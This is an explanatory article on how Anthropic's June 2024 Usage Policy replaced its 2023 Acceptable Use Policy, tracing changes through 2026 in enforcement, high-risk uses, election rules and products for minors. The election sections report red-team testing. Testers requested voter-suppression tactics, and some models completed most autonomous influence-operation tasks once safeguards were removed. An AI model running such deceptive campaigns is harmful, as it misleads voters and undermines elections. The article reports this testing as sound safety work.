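# Anthropic's June 2024 Usage Policy: what changed when it replaced the Acceptable Use Policy

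## What is the Usage Policy, and what did it replace in June 2024?

Anthropic's Usage Policy sets the rules for how people and businesses may use Claude, the American company's family of AI models. It took effect under that name on June 6, 2024, replacing the Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) of September 15, 2023. The 2024 revision applied most prohibitions to every user, whereas the AUP had a separate list for businesses. The revision also set conditions on uses in fields such as law, health and hiring. Anthropic has issued three further versions since, the latest in November 2026.

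Many AI developers have a policy of this kind. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares those of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. It defines such a policy by its legally binding restrictions on use. A model card, which developers publish to describe a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but a user who ignores that list breaks no contract. Developers who release a model for download increasingly write the restrictions into its licence. Those who keep it on their own servers, as Anthropic does, often put them in their terms of service.

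### A contract term and the people it binds

The Usage Policy governs users' conduct. Claude's responses depend on its training and on automatic filters, and may not match the policy. A user who makes a request the policy forbids has broken the rules even if Claude answers it, and a refusal doesn't prove a violation. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now in force tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the previous version linked blocks and violations more closely, by reserving Anthropic's right to block or modify outputs when a user's input violated the policy.

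Individual users contract directly with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect that February, covered the Claude.ai website and the paid Claude Pro plan. Anthropic described the terms as a contract that includes the AUP, and anyone who used the service accepted both. If Anthropic believed that a subscriber had breached the terms, it could end the subscription without notice or a refund.

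Businesses accept a different agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which date from January. These terms incorporated the AUP "by reference", which made it part of the contract, and Anthropic kept the right to update it. They apply to the API, the programming interface through which developers build Claude into their own products, so they also determine how the policy applies to someone who talks to Claude inside another company's app. That person may never have agreed to anything with Anthropic, but the app's maker has, and must use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its customers and end users comply as well.

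"Reasonable efforts" is a loose standard, but other terms of the agreement gave app makers reason to take it seriously. Anthropic could suspend a company's access if it reasonably believed that any of the company's users was violating the AUP. The company also had to defend Anthropic against third-party lawsuits over such violations and pay the resulting judgments. The agreement generally capped each side's liability at twelve months of fees, but the cap did not apply to this duty.

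Thomson Reuters, the legal and business information company, for example, included the rules of its supplier, Anthropic, in the terms for its own customers. It posted Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) in full on its website as "Exhibit F" to a contract.

Later versions name these indirect users explicitly. Rijo reports that the 2025 text applied to anyone able to submit inputs, including through resellers. The 2026 text lists customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and the end users of products that integrate Claude. Anthropic probably still has no direct contract claim against an end user who has never accepted its terms, so the app maker's promise to Anthropic continues to matter.

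### The Acceptable Use Policy of September 2023

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) was a short document. It opened with a few general remarks, among them a request that users check Claude's answers for themselves, since generative models can produce false, harmful or biased material. A list of prohibited uses followed. It applied to everyone and had seven headings, each naming a kind of content:

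- abusive or fraudulent content, such as spam, phishing and malware
- content that sexually exploits or abuses children, which Anthropic undertook to report to the authorities where appropriate
- deceptive or misleading content, from disinformation campaigns to fake reviews
- content on illegal or highly regulated goods and services, including drugs, weapons and sports betting
- psychologically or emotionally harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm
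- sexually explicit content, including erotic chats
- violent, hateful or threatening content

Some rules were listed under unexpected headings. The ban on using Claude's answers to train another AI model was under abusive or fraudulent content, next to spam, while pyramid schemes and plagiarism were under deception. Readers who wanted to know whether a project was allowed had to go through the whole list. Anthropic gave an email address for businesses that were still unsure.

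The next list also had seven entries, and it applied only to businesses, in addition to the first. Businesses could not use Claude for political campaigning or lobbying, for covertly tracking or surveilling people, or for social scoring, which means rating individuals on their trustworthiness or social behavior. They also could not use it to decide on parole or sentencing, to make automated decisions about who qualifies for credit, or to make automated decisions about jobs and housing. The last entry banned law enforcement uses, except that U.S. agencies could use Claude for back-office work and certain kinds of data analysis, such as locating missing persons.

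Finally, the AUP set two conditions for businesses that used Claude in giving legal, medical or financial advice to consumers. A qualified professional in the field had to review the material before it went to the consumer (the "human-in-the-loop" requirement), and the business had to disclose that it was using Anthropic's services to inform its advice. Any business whose customers dealt with Claude directly, for instance through a chatbot, also had to tell them that they were talking to an AI system.

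This layout depended on distinguishing businesses from everyone else, but the AUP did not define a business. Under the consumer terms of February 2024, an individual could hold an API key, and so could build and release an app without acting for any company. Whether the seven business prohibitions applied to such a developer was open to interpretation.

### The change of 2024 and the versions since

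Anthropic announced the new policy on May 10, 2024, in a post titled "Updating our Usage Policy". The date comes from Plushcap's *May 2024 Summaries* (2024), a catalogue of company blog posts, and is consistent with Anthropic's *Newsroom*, which lists the announcement between the launch of the Team plan (May 1) and Claude's arrival in Europe (May 14). The policy took effect on June 6, so some accounts date the change to May and others to June. Anthropic wrote in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) that it had updated the policy "in May".

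Another version followed on June 26, 2024, twenty days after the first, and stayed in effect for almost fifteen months. Anthropic announced its replacement in August 2025, in *Usage policy update*, and put it into effect on September 15. Anthropic published the current version on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. Rijo counts five versions in the official version history, beginning with the AUP of September 2023. There were probably earlier ones, since the copy that Thomson Reuters posted is labeled "Version 1.4".

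According to Plushcap's summary, Anthropic's 2024 announcement was meant to clarify which applications the company allows, in order to protect users and ensure responsible use. The summary also says that Anthropic merged earlier sections into a single set of rules for all users. Website Planet's news report *Anthropic Defines Rules for Kids To Use Its AI* also says that Anthropic restructured the policy so that it does not distinguish between individual and business users.

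Anthropic gave more specific reasons in a support article, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*. It restructured the policy to give more detail about the individuals and organizations it covers. It separated out "high-risk use cases" because they pose an elevated risk of harm, and it added disclosure requirements so that organizations would help their own users understand that they are dealing with an AI system. The article also covers changes to the consumer terms and the privacy policy, and it opens with the iPhone app, the Team plan and the launch in the European Union. The rewrite was thus part of a general overhaul of Anthropic's legal documents while the company was selling to more kinds of customers in more places.

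These reasons describe the new text fairly, though the article makes the disclosure rules sound newer than they were. The AUP already required businesses to identify their chatbots as AI and set special conditions for legal, medical and financial advice. In 2024 Anthropic widened both sets of duties and gave each its own section.

The new name changed very little. The first sentence of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) gives "Acceptable Use Policy" and "AUP" as other names for the document. The current version does the same, and its web address still contains "aup". The European edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect on May 13 while the old policy was still in force, introduced the document as the Usage Policy and called it the Acceptable Use Policy a few paragraphs later. More than a year afterwards, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) still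 referred to "our Acceptable Use Policy". Whether or not Anthropic planned it, keeping both names made it clear which document existing contracts meant when they referred to the AUP.

### The new layout

The 2024 text has three parts. The first, the Universal Usage Standards, applies to "all users including individuals, developers, and businesses". Naming developers made it clear that the standards cover a lone programmer with an API key. This part has twelve headings, up from seven in the AUP. Anthropic phrased each as a command about conduct, such as "Do Not Compromise Critical Infrastructure", rather than naming a type of content as the AUP had. It also moved most of the former business prohibitions into this part. Rijo counts 14 headings in the 2025 version and 15 in the 2026 version.

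The second part, the High-Risk Use Case Requirements, covers seven fields: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically generated media content. Anthropic permits these uses only with human review and disclosure, roughly the same two requirements the AUP had set for professional advice.

Under the third part, the Disclosure Requirements, operators of customer-facing chatbots and organizations whose products let minors interact with Claude must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not the use counts as high-risk. An introduction before the three parts sets out the enforcement rules and allows Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with some government customers.

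### Enforcement

The introduction to the 2024 Usage Policy lists different consequences for violators than the AUP's introduction did. The AUP listed a warning, a change to the safety settings of the user's product, and suspension. The Usage Policy listed throttling (restricting how much a customer can use the service), suspension and termination. The 2025 wording kept those three, and Rijo quotes it alongside the 2026 wording.

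| Version in effect from | When Anthropic may act | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2023 | "If we discover" a violation | Warn, adjust safety settings, suspend |
| June 6, 2024 | "If we learn" of a violation | Throttle, suspend, terminate |
| September 15, 2025 | "If we learn" of a violation | Throttle, suspend, terminate |
| November 12, 2026 | "If we suspect" a possible violation | Warn, throttle, limit, suspend, terminate |

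The 2024 wording gave Anthropic little new power, though it is harsher on paper because it removed the mildest sanction and added the most severe one. The consumer terms of February 2024 already allowed Anthropic to terminate an account over a breach. The commercial terms allowed immediate suspension, and termination for a material breach that the customer failed to cure within 30 days. The new sentence brought the policy closer to contracts that customers had already accepted.

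The 2024 Usage Policy also states that Anthropic's Trust and Safety team will "implement detections and monitoring" to enforce the rules. The AUP did not mention this.

Anthropic still used milder measures in practice. Five months after the announcement, its account of its election work described automated enforcement systems that people audited. Anthropic also modified prompts on Claude.ai, which resembles the adjusted safety settings of 2023, and audited how customers used its API. It worked with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud to catch election-related misuse of Claude on those platforms. It suspended accounts only "in some extreme cases".

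## Which prohibitions became universal, and which became conditions?

In June 2024 Anthropic extended five of the AUP's seven business prohibitions to every user: those on political campaigning and lobbying, covert tracking, social scoring, parole and sentencing decisions, and law enforcement. It replaced the other two, on automated decisions about credit and about jobs and housing, with conditions on those uses. Most of the other changes added detail to rules that already applied to everyone.

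The first twelve rows below are the Universal Usage Standards, in Anthropic's order. The last three are rules from the High-Risk Use Case Requirements.

| Place in 2024 | Place in the 2023 AUP | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Compromise Children's Safety | Child sexual exploitation or abuse | Stricter: adds trafficking, sextortion and concealing abuse |
| Do Not Compromise Critical Infrastructure | No heading of its own | Mostly new |
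| Do Not Incite Violence or Hateful Behavior | Violent, hateful or threatening content | Stricter: adds depicting support for extremists |
| Do Not Compromise Someone's Privacy or Identity | Abusive or fraudulent content; deceptive content | Stricter: names health, biometric and neural data |
| Do Not Create or Facilitate the Exchange of Illegal […] Weapons or Goods | Illegal or highly regulated goods or services | Looser on sports betting, otherwise reworded |
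| Do Not Create Psychologically or Emotionally Harmful Content | Psychologically or emotionally harmful content | Stricter: adds disordered eating, body shaming, gore and animal cruelty |
| Do Not Spread Misinformation | Deceptive content ("disinformation campaigns") | Stricter: no organized campaign necessary |
| Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections | Business list | Stricter: binds everyone |
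| Do Not Use for Criminal Justice, Law Enforcement, Censorship or Surveillance Purposes | Business list; deceptive content (tracking) | Stricter: binds everyone and adds three bans |
| Do Not Engage in Fraudulent, Abusive, or Predatory Practices | Abusive or fraudulent content; deceptive content | Stricter: adds payday loans, abusive debt collection and counterfeits |
| Do Not Abuse our Platform | Abusive or fraudulent content | Stricter on jailbreaks and ban evasion, looser on AI training |
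| Do Not Generate Sexually Explicit Content | Sexually explicit content | Mostly reworded |
| High-risk: finance (credit decisions) | Business list | Looser: allowed on conditions |
| High-risk: employment and housing | Business list | Looser: allowed on conditions |
| High-risk: legal, medical and financial advice | Additional requirements for businesses | Looser: review covers less of the content |

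### Business rules that now bind everyone

Anthropic made the rule on social scoring universal and kept its wording almost unchanged. A private person who used Claude to rate acquaintances on their trustworthiness now broke the policy too.

Few private individuals decide on parole, so extending that ban mattered more for public bodies. Anthropic had put the ban on parole and sentencing decisions under "Prohibited Business Use Cases", although courts and parole boards are not ordinarily considered businesses. It probably meant the list to cover public bodies, since the list made exceptions for U.S. law enforcement organizations, but the 2024 wording removed the doubt. The new wording also made parole and sentencing examples of a wider ban on "determinations on criminal justice applications", which would presumably cover bail as well.

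The ban on tracking was already partly universal. The 2023 policy barred everyone from tracking a person's "location, behavior, or communication" without consent. It also barred businesses from gathering information on individuals or groups to track them or report on their identity, with facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. The 2024 policy merged the two rules, so the examples applied to everyone.

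The merger loosened the rule slightly for businesses because the entire new clause depended on consent. The 2023 business rule had no consent test, although its title did say "covertly". A company whose customers had agreed to facial recognition therefore had a stronger argument in 2024 than before that the policy allowed it.

The new policy still prohibited police uses, except for back-office work and certain kinds of data analysis. Anthropic added internal training to the back-office examples and stopped limiting the exceptions to U.S. agencies, so a police force in another country could also use Claude to summarize documents. It narrowed the exception for data analysis. Besides the search for missing persons, the AUP had allowed "other applications", while the new policy allowed only "other related applications".

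### New bans on surveillance and sabotage

Three bans under the surveillance heading had no counterpart in the 2023 policy. Users could not build or support systems that infer people's emotions. They could not use Claude to sort people by biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. And they could not use it to identify content for a government to censor.

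The clause on emotions was very broad. Read literally, it covered a call center's tool for flagging angry customers, which has little to do with surveillance or policing.

Some of these rules closely resemble the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March 2024. The Act bans biometric categorization that infers the same traits, some forms of social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also has counterparts to two clauses that Anthropic placed under fraud, one on subliminal techniques that distort behavior and one on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. However, Anthropic did not mention the Act in its support article on the 2024 changes, and referred only to "regulatory developments" when it announced the 2025 version.

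The standard on critical infrastructure changed less. The AUP already prohibited breaking into computer systems and encouraging violence against property, which would cover most attacks on a power grid. In 2024 Anthropic explicitly named power grids, water treatment, telecommunications, air traffic control, voting machines, healthcare databases and financial markets as targets. It also prohibited interfering with military bases.

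Anthropic has since revised the surveillance standard. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes the 2025 heading as "Criminal Justice, Censorship, Surveillance, or Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". The word "Prohibited" implies that other law enforcement uses are acceptable. Anthropic said that the old list of exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses it permitted, and that the new wording did not change what was allowed.

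The version now in force is stricter than the 2024 text in some places and looser in others. It forbids using Claude even to suggest decisions in criminal justice, including decisions to investigate, charge, arrest or prosecute. The tracking clause covers a person's property, online activities and associations, and it applies to analysis of data collected earlier. But the policy bans social scoring only "without notification or their consent", which suggests that telling people may be enough. The ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical or safety reasons. The general ban on police uses now covers only those that violate people's liberty, civil liberties or human rights, and police and courts may use Claude for legal research.

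### Rules that disappeared or softened

In 2024, Anthropic dropped the AUP's ban on using Claude to "gamble or bet on sports" and gave no reason in its support article. Illegal betting still broke the policy because Anthropic kept a general ban on illegal activity. But people could now ask Claude for help with a wager where sports betting is legal.

In 2024 Anthropic narrowed its outright 2023 ban on training other AI models to "unauthorized" training, which left room for agreements with customers. It also narrowed the AUP's ban on violating "any natural person's rights, including privacy rights" to cover only privacy rights.

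Anthropic also removed the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a term for networks of accounts that hide who runs them. The new bans on misinformation and fake personas prohibited much of the same activity, and the phrase returned in 2026 in a section on deceptive campaigns. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules already prohibited this, but they were scattered across several sections.

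### Credit, hiring and housing

Anthropic's main concession in the 2024 policy was to let any customer use its models for loan approvals, resume screening, and decisions on leases and home loans, provided the customer arranged human review and disclosure. The policy classed these as high-risk uses.

The only clearly new permission was for Claude to propose a decision that a professional then approved or changed. The AUP had banned automated decisions, but a bank could arguably still have Claude analyze an application if a loan officer made the decision. Under the 2024 rules, a qualified professional had to review each decision before it became final, so a bank still could not let Claude reject borrowers on its own. The new policy also attached conditions to assisted decisions that had carried none in 2023, which could mean more work for a cautious lender that already kept a person in charge.

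Anthropic defined the seven high-risk fields broadly, in most cases as any integration "related to" a subject:

- **Legal:** interpretation, guidance and decisions with legal implications
- **Healthcare:** diagnosis, patient care and medical guidance, but not wellness advice on matters such as sleep or nutrition
- **Insurance:** underwriting, claims processing and coverage decisions
- **Finance:** investment advice, loan approvals and creditworthiness
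- **Employment and housing:** resume screening, hiring tools, leases and home loans
- **Academic testing, accreditation and admissions:** scoring or ranking prospective students, language and professional exams, and the certification of schools
- **Media or professional journalistic content:** generating content automatically and publishing it

Businesses in these fields had to have a qualified professional in the field review Claude's material before releasing it or making a decision final, but only if two conditions were met. Claude had to be providing advice, a recommendation or a "subjective decision" that directly affected individuals, and either the material had to be going to consumers or the general public or the decision had to be about an individual. Anthropic "strongly encouraged" review of other content and interactions but did not require it. For example, an insurer needed a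 reviewer before it denied a claim on Claude's recommendation, but not before it published a general guide Claude had written on filing claims.

The AUP's review rule covered only legal, medical and financial advice, but it was stricter in those areas because a professional had to review "any content" that went to consumers. In 2023, a law firm that sent clients a Claude-written explanation of how small claims courts work needed a lawyer to check it. Under the 2024 policy it probably did not, as long as the explanation gave no advice on the client's own case. The 2024 rule also protected people who were not the business's customers, such as tenants applying for a flat, because it covered decisions about any individual.

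These conditions fitted automated journalism badly. A match report that Claude wrote from a table of scores belonged to a high-risk field but contained no advice or decisions about anyone, so on a literal reading, review was optional. The disclosure rule required customers to disclose that Claude had helped to inform their "decisions or recommendations", which a match report also lacks.

### A company that ranks job applicants

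Suppose a company has Claude read and rank 500 applications, then interviews the top 20. Anthropic's rules for this use have changed with each major version of its policy.

Under the 2023 AUP, the answer depended on what counted as "automated decisions". If the company's software rejected the other 480 applicants without anyone looking at them, the company broke the ban on automated decisions about employability. If a recruiter treated the ranking as one piece of evidence, the company had a reasonable argument that a person was deciding. In that case, the AUP did not require the company to do anything more for the applicants, because the policy's review and disclosure rules for advice did not cover hiring.

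The 2024 text made clear that the company could rank applicants with Claude, but a qualified professional had to review the decisions before they became final. On a strict reading, that included the 480 rejections as well as the 20 invitations. Anthropic did not specify who counts as qualified in hiring, but an experienced recruiter would be the natural choice. The duty to disclose was weaker, because the company had to inform its "customers or end users", and a job applicant isn't clearly either. If the company had bought the ranking tool, the vendor could argue that the company was its customer and that it had no duty to inform the applicants.

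In 2025 the requirements became less clear. Anthropic still listed employment as a high-risk use, but said that the requirements applied only when Claude's outputs were "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. A ranking of applicants that only the recruiter sees is not consumer-facing. But the policy itself, as quoted in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms, required review of "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers", and a rejection directly affects the applicant. The safer reading was that the company still needed a reviewer. It probably did not have to tell the applicants, because the disclosure clause covered only outputs that went directly to individuals or consumers.

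The 2026 version resolves most of this. Anthropic lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as a high-risk activity, and the requirements no longer depend on whether the output is consumer-facing. Someone with relevant training or experience must "meaningfully review" the ranking before the company acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. Approving 480 rejections with one click would be hard to defend as meaningful review. The company must also clearly tell applicants that it used AI, though it need not name Claude or Anthropic.

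These conditions don't apply to some related tasks. The company may have Claude summarize resumes for a recruiter who then ranks the applicants. It may also have Claude apply a fixed rule, such as removing applicants who lack a required license, if Claude makes no judgment about the person.

Anthropic described most of the 2026 changes as clarifications of existing rules. For this employer, the duty to inform applicants is more than a clarification, because neither the 2024 nor the 2025 wording clearly imposed it.

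### Eleven areas and a set of machines

The 2026 version replaced the seven fields with eleven "High-risk Areas": legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Most came from splitting the older fields. Credit had been part of finance, for example, and housing had shared an entry with employment. Public benefits and services had no entry of its own in 2024.

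Anthropic also now defined the areas by particular acts instead of covering anything "related to" a subject. Under finance, the conditions apply to personalized recommendations to buy or sell specific investments and to advice on an individual's own taxes, but not to explanations of how investing works. Some favorable decisions also need no human review where the law permits. For example, an insurer may let Claude approve a claim for full payment, but a person must review a reduced payment.

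Automated journalism is no longer on the high-risk list. Rijo points out that the 2025 version still classed automatically generated content for external publication as high-risk. A publisher can now run such articles without meeting the high-risk conditions, but it may not spread them through a network of supposedly independent sites to hide their common source.

The largest addition concerns hardware. Anthropic set controls for six kinds of "High-risk Physical Actions", which apply when equipment acts on Claude's output without human approval:

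- moving through spaces where people may be present
- applying enough force to injure someone
- controlling hazardous energy or materials
- acting on the human body, for instance by adjusting a drug dose
- controlling safety systems such as alarms and emergency shutoffs
- running industrial processes in which a fault could cause injury

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on Claude's output, must enforce limits such as those on speed, force and temperature. If Claude tells a warehouse robot to move too fast, the robot's own controller must block the command. Household devices are exempt if they operate within the manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or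 inconvenience.

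## What did the new policy say about elections and about minors?

In June 2024 Anthropic stopped allowing anyone to use Claude to campaign or lobby, even honestly, and began allowing other companies to offer Claude-based products to people under 18. Anthropic's own consumer apps are still for adults only. It has since lifted most of the ban on political persuasion.

### Five clauses on politics

The AUP's entry on "political campaigning or lobbying" covered targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, and political advocacy in general. It applied only to businesses, so individuals had to follow only the general rules on deceptive content.

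Anthropic had not always described the ban as limited to businesses. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), a post from February, states that the company did not allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns. In May, Anthropic added a note to the post saying that the new policy gave "greater clarity" on what counted as lobbying and campaigning. Anthropic may therefore have seen the universal ban as a clarification of an existing rule, but it would have been new to an individual who had relied on the text of the AUP.

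The 2024 standard has five clauses. Two of them ban persuasion:

- promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", which includes asking for votes, donations or public support
- lobbying officials, legislators or regulators over laws, regulations or policies

The other three mainly concern deception and disruption:

- campaigns that use false or misleading information to discredit people or institutions
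- disrupting elections or other civic processes, for instance by targeting voting machines or obstructing the count
- false or misleading information about candidates, election rules or how to vote, and discouraging people from taking part

The persuasion clauses apply even if the content is true and the audience is small. The words "issue or position" extend them beyond elections, so on a literal reading, a student who had Claude write an essay in favor of a carbon tax broke the policy. The last clause's wording on discouraging participation has no exception for honest arguments, so an open call to boycott a referendum would break it.

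### A charity writes to a legislator

Suppose a housing charity has Claude draft a letter urging a legislator to vote for a bill on rent support. The letter's facts are accurate, and the charity signs it.

Under the 2023 AUP, a charity's letter to a legislator was lobbying and broke the policy if the charity counted as a business. Otherwise, the charity could send it, just as a tenant could write to the same legislator on their own behalf.

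The 2024 policy prohibited both letters, even if they were honest, because each was an attempt to influence a legislator's decision on a specific bill, which is how the policy described lobbying. Neither letter would have violated the clauses on deception and disruption. The charity could presumably still ask Claude to summarize the bill or explain the committee's procedure, since neither task is an attempt to influence anyone, and then write the letter itself.

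In its February post, Anthropic said it made the rule this broad out of caution about a new technology. The breadth also made the rule easier to enforce, because a reviewer who found the charity's letter had to decide only whether it was lobbying, not whether its claims about rents were misleading. But much of the burden fell on honest users, since other rules already prohibited most deception.

### How Anthropic enforced the election rules in 2024

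Anthropic had trained its automated enforcement systems to detect misinformation and influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. When Anthropic found misuse, it usually sent a warning. People reviewed more severe measures, such as suspensions, to avoid punishing users by mistake.

The company also tested Claude. In "Policy Vulnerability Testing", which involved outside experts, testers asked about candidates, issues and voting procedures to look for errors and bias. Then they asked for things the policy prohibited, such as voter suppression tactics. Automated tests checked whether Claude treated candidates evenly, how often it refused harmful requests, and whether it would help profile voters.

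Anthropic directed people who asked Claude how to vote to other sources, because Claude could invent an answer or have outdated information. A pop-up offered American users a link to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organization Democracy Works, and from May it offered users in the European Union a link to the European Parliament's elections site. Outdated information became a problem when France called a snap election that summer, because Anthropic had trained its model only on data up to April. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) recounts that the company responded by making the cutoff date clearer in Claude's standing instructions and in the election banner.

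According to the same review, published in December, Anthropic ran more than a dozen rounds of vulnerability testing that year and tested Claude's responses to misinformation daily during the U.S. election period. It took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators. Election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across its products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the U.S. vote.

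Anthropic used Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into general topics, to study what people were asking. In the week of the election, about two-thirds of election-related conversations were requests for Claude to explain or analyze politics, including policies, current events and voting patterns. A small proportion broke the policy, mostly through political campaigning.

These figures come from Anthropic itself. The 100 enforcement actions cover only misuse that the company detected, so they are not a full count of violations. It is also unclear how many of the campaigning violations involved deception, because the 2024 rules prohibited even a volunteer's request for an honest leaflet.

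### The objection, and the narrower rule of 2025

Users objected that the ban hindered legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic accepted this when it announced a revised policy in August 2025, but wrote that the original ban had been appropriate while the risks to democratic processes were unknown.

The objection is strongest for political writing, since most of it argues for something. The 2024 policy did not forbid research or education as such, and a teacher could have Claude explain how a bill becomes law. But policy research often ends with a recommendation, and civics classes often practice persuasive speeches. The policy's wording allowed a think tank or a debate class to research an issue with Claude, but not to write the recommendation or speech with it.

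Anthropic replaced the general ban with prohibitions on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or involve "voter and campaign targeting". The charity could now send its letter. Targeting was still banned even when the message was honest, because Anthropic also wanted to prevent invasive uses. The June 2024 text had not named voter targeting, but its ban on all campaigning made naming it largely unnecessary.

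Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes testing Claude on 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as "creating campaign content." Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the rates were 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

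Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks when tested without safeguards. These results support keeping strict rules on deceptive campaigns, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the charity's letter.

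### Honest targeting in 2026

The policy now in force has no general ban on voter or campaign targeting. A candidate may use Claude to write one honest message for renters and another for homeowners. Some targeting methods still break other rules. For example, profiling individual voters from their browsing histories without their consent would probably violate the surveillance standard.

The election standard, now called "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes", covers deception, intimidation and disruption. It bans mass automated calls or messages that hide their artificial origin, and material that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, campaign or election authority. Discouraging people from voting now violates the standard only if it involves deception or intimidation, so an honest call for a boycott is allowed.

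The rule on candidates' chatbots has probably changed too. In February 2024, Anthropic did not let candidates build chatbots that pretended to be them. The 2026 wording probably allows a chatbot that a candidate has authorized and that identifies itself as AI, because it does not falsely claim to speak for anyone.

| Use of Claude | September 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
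| Honest letter to a legislator | Banned for businesses | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Honest leaflet for a candidate | Banned for businesses | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Honest messages targeted at particular voters | Banned for businesses | Banned | Banned | Allowed, within the privacy and tracking rules |
| Letters from invented constituents | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The charity still has to be open about who is speaking. If it had Claude write 500 letters from tenants who do not exist, it would break the rules against fake personas and against misrepresenting how many people hold a view. Hiding that a property developer had paid for the original letter would also be a violation.

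### What Anthropic measured in 2026

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from a single week. The company used a tool called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic says that Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of researcher-written questions about each one.

| Type of conversation | Share of U.S. conversations on Claude.ai |
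|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting specifically | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Requests that broke the election rules | 0.002% |

The last figure, 0.002%, is very small but imprecise. If the conversations were a simple random sample, it represents about five of them, so a few errors in Claude's classification would change it considerably. The analysis also covered only the consumer app, and an organized influence operation might well use the API.

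A comparison with 2024 would not show whether misuse had fallen, because Anthropic had changed both its method and its rules. The rules were now narrower, so much of what violated them in 2024 was allowed.

Political use rose sharply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of U.S. conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, though in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help deciding. Anthropic again described misuse as rare. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that users got information from Claude rather than recommendations, but it used data from Anthropic's Economic Index, so it is not a fully independent check.

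### Products for people under 18

The 2024 policy allowed organizations to let minors use products built on Anthropic's API if they met the disclosure duty and followed separate guidelines in Anthropic's help center. According to Plushcap's summary of the May announcement, the permission depended on certain safety features. Website Planet reported that Anthropic had not previously let its users open its models to anyone under 18.

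The earlier bar on minors is hard to find in the contracts. The AUP's only rule on minors concerned sexual exploitation and abuse. Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), which covered both individuals and companies, set no minimum age, and neither did the commercial terms of January 2024. The consumer terms of February 2024 required users to be at least 18, or older if local law set a higher age for consenting to the service.

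Those terms applied only to individuals, so they set no age limit for the users of a company's app. Anthropic may have stated a ban on serving minors elsewhere, such as in help pages, or enforced one in its dealings with customers. But a company that read only its contract and the AUP would have found no rule against serving minors. For that company, the 2024 policy added duties and lifted no written ban.

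Anthropic kept the age limit for its own consumer apps. A 15-year-old may use a tutoring app built on Claude, if its maker allows it, but may not open a Claude.ai account. Anthropic says in its guidelines that it leaves safeguards to the app's maker partly because the maker is best placed to know how its users will interact with the product.

### Which safeguards are mandatory

Website Planet's 2024 report presented the safeguards for minors as obligations. The guidelines, in their 2026 form, are less strict about most of them.

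| Safeguard | Status in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system | Required |
| Complying with child-safety and privacy laws | Required |
| Stating that compliance publicly, for example on a website | Recommended |
| Age verification | Recommended, as one possible measure |
| Content moderation and filtering | Recommended, as one possible measure |
| Monitoring and reporting of problems | Recommended, as one possible measure |
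| Educational resources on safe use | Recommended, as one possible measure |
| Anthropic's child-safety instructions for the model, if it provides them | Recommended |

The laws include the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts how online services in the United States collect personal data from children under 13.

"Recommended" is somewhat misleading here, because the Usage Policy says organizations "must" comply with the guidelines, while the guidelines mostly say "should". Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* also leaves it unclear whether the safeguards are mandatory. It refers to the safeguards Anthropic "requires" for minors and then to "a range of possible measures".

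Anthropic says it will audit organizations periodically. If one has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them, and may suspend or terminate its account if it doesn't. A tutoring company without age checks is therefore probably not in breach from the first day, provided it has other suitable protections, but it would have to add the checks if Anthropic asked for them.

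### The separate rules on child exploitation

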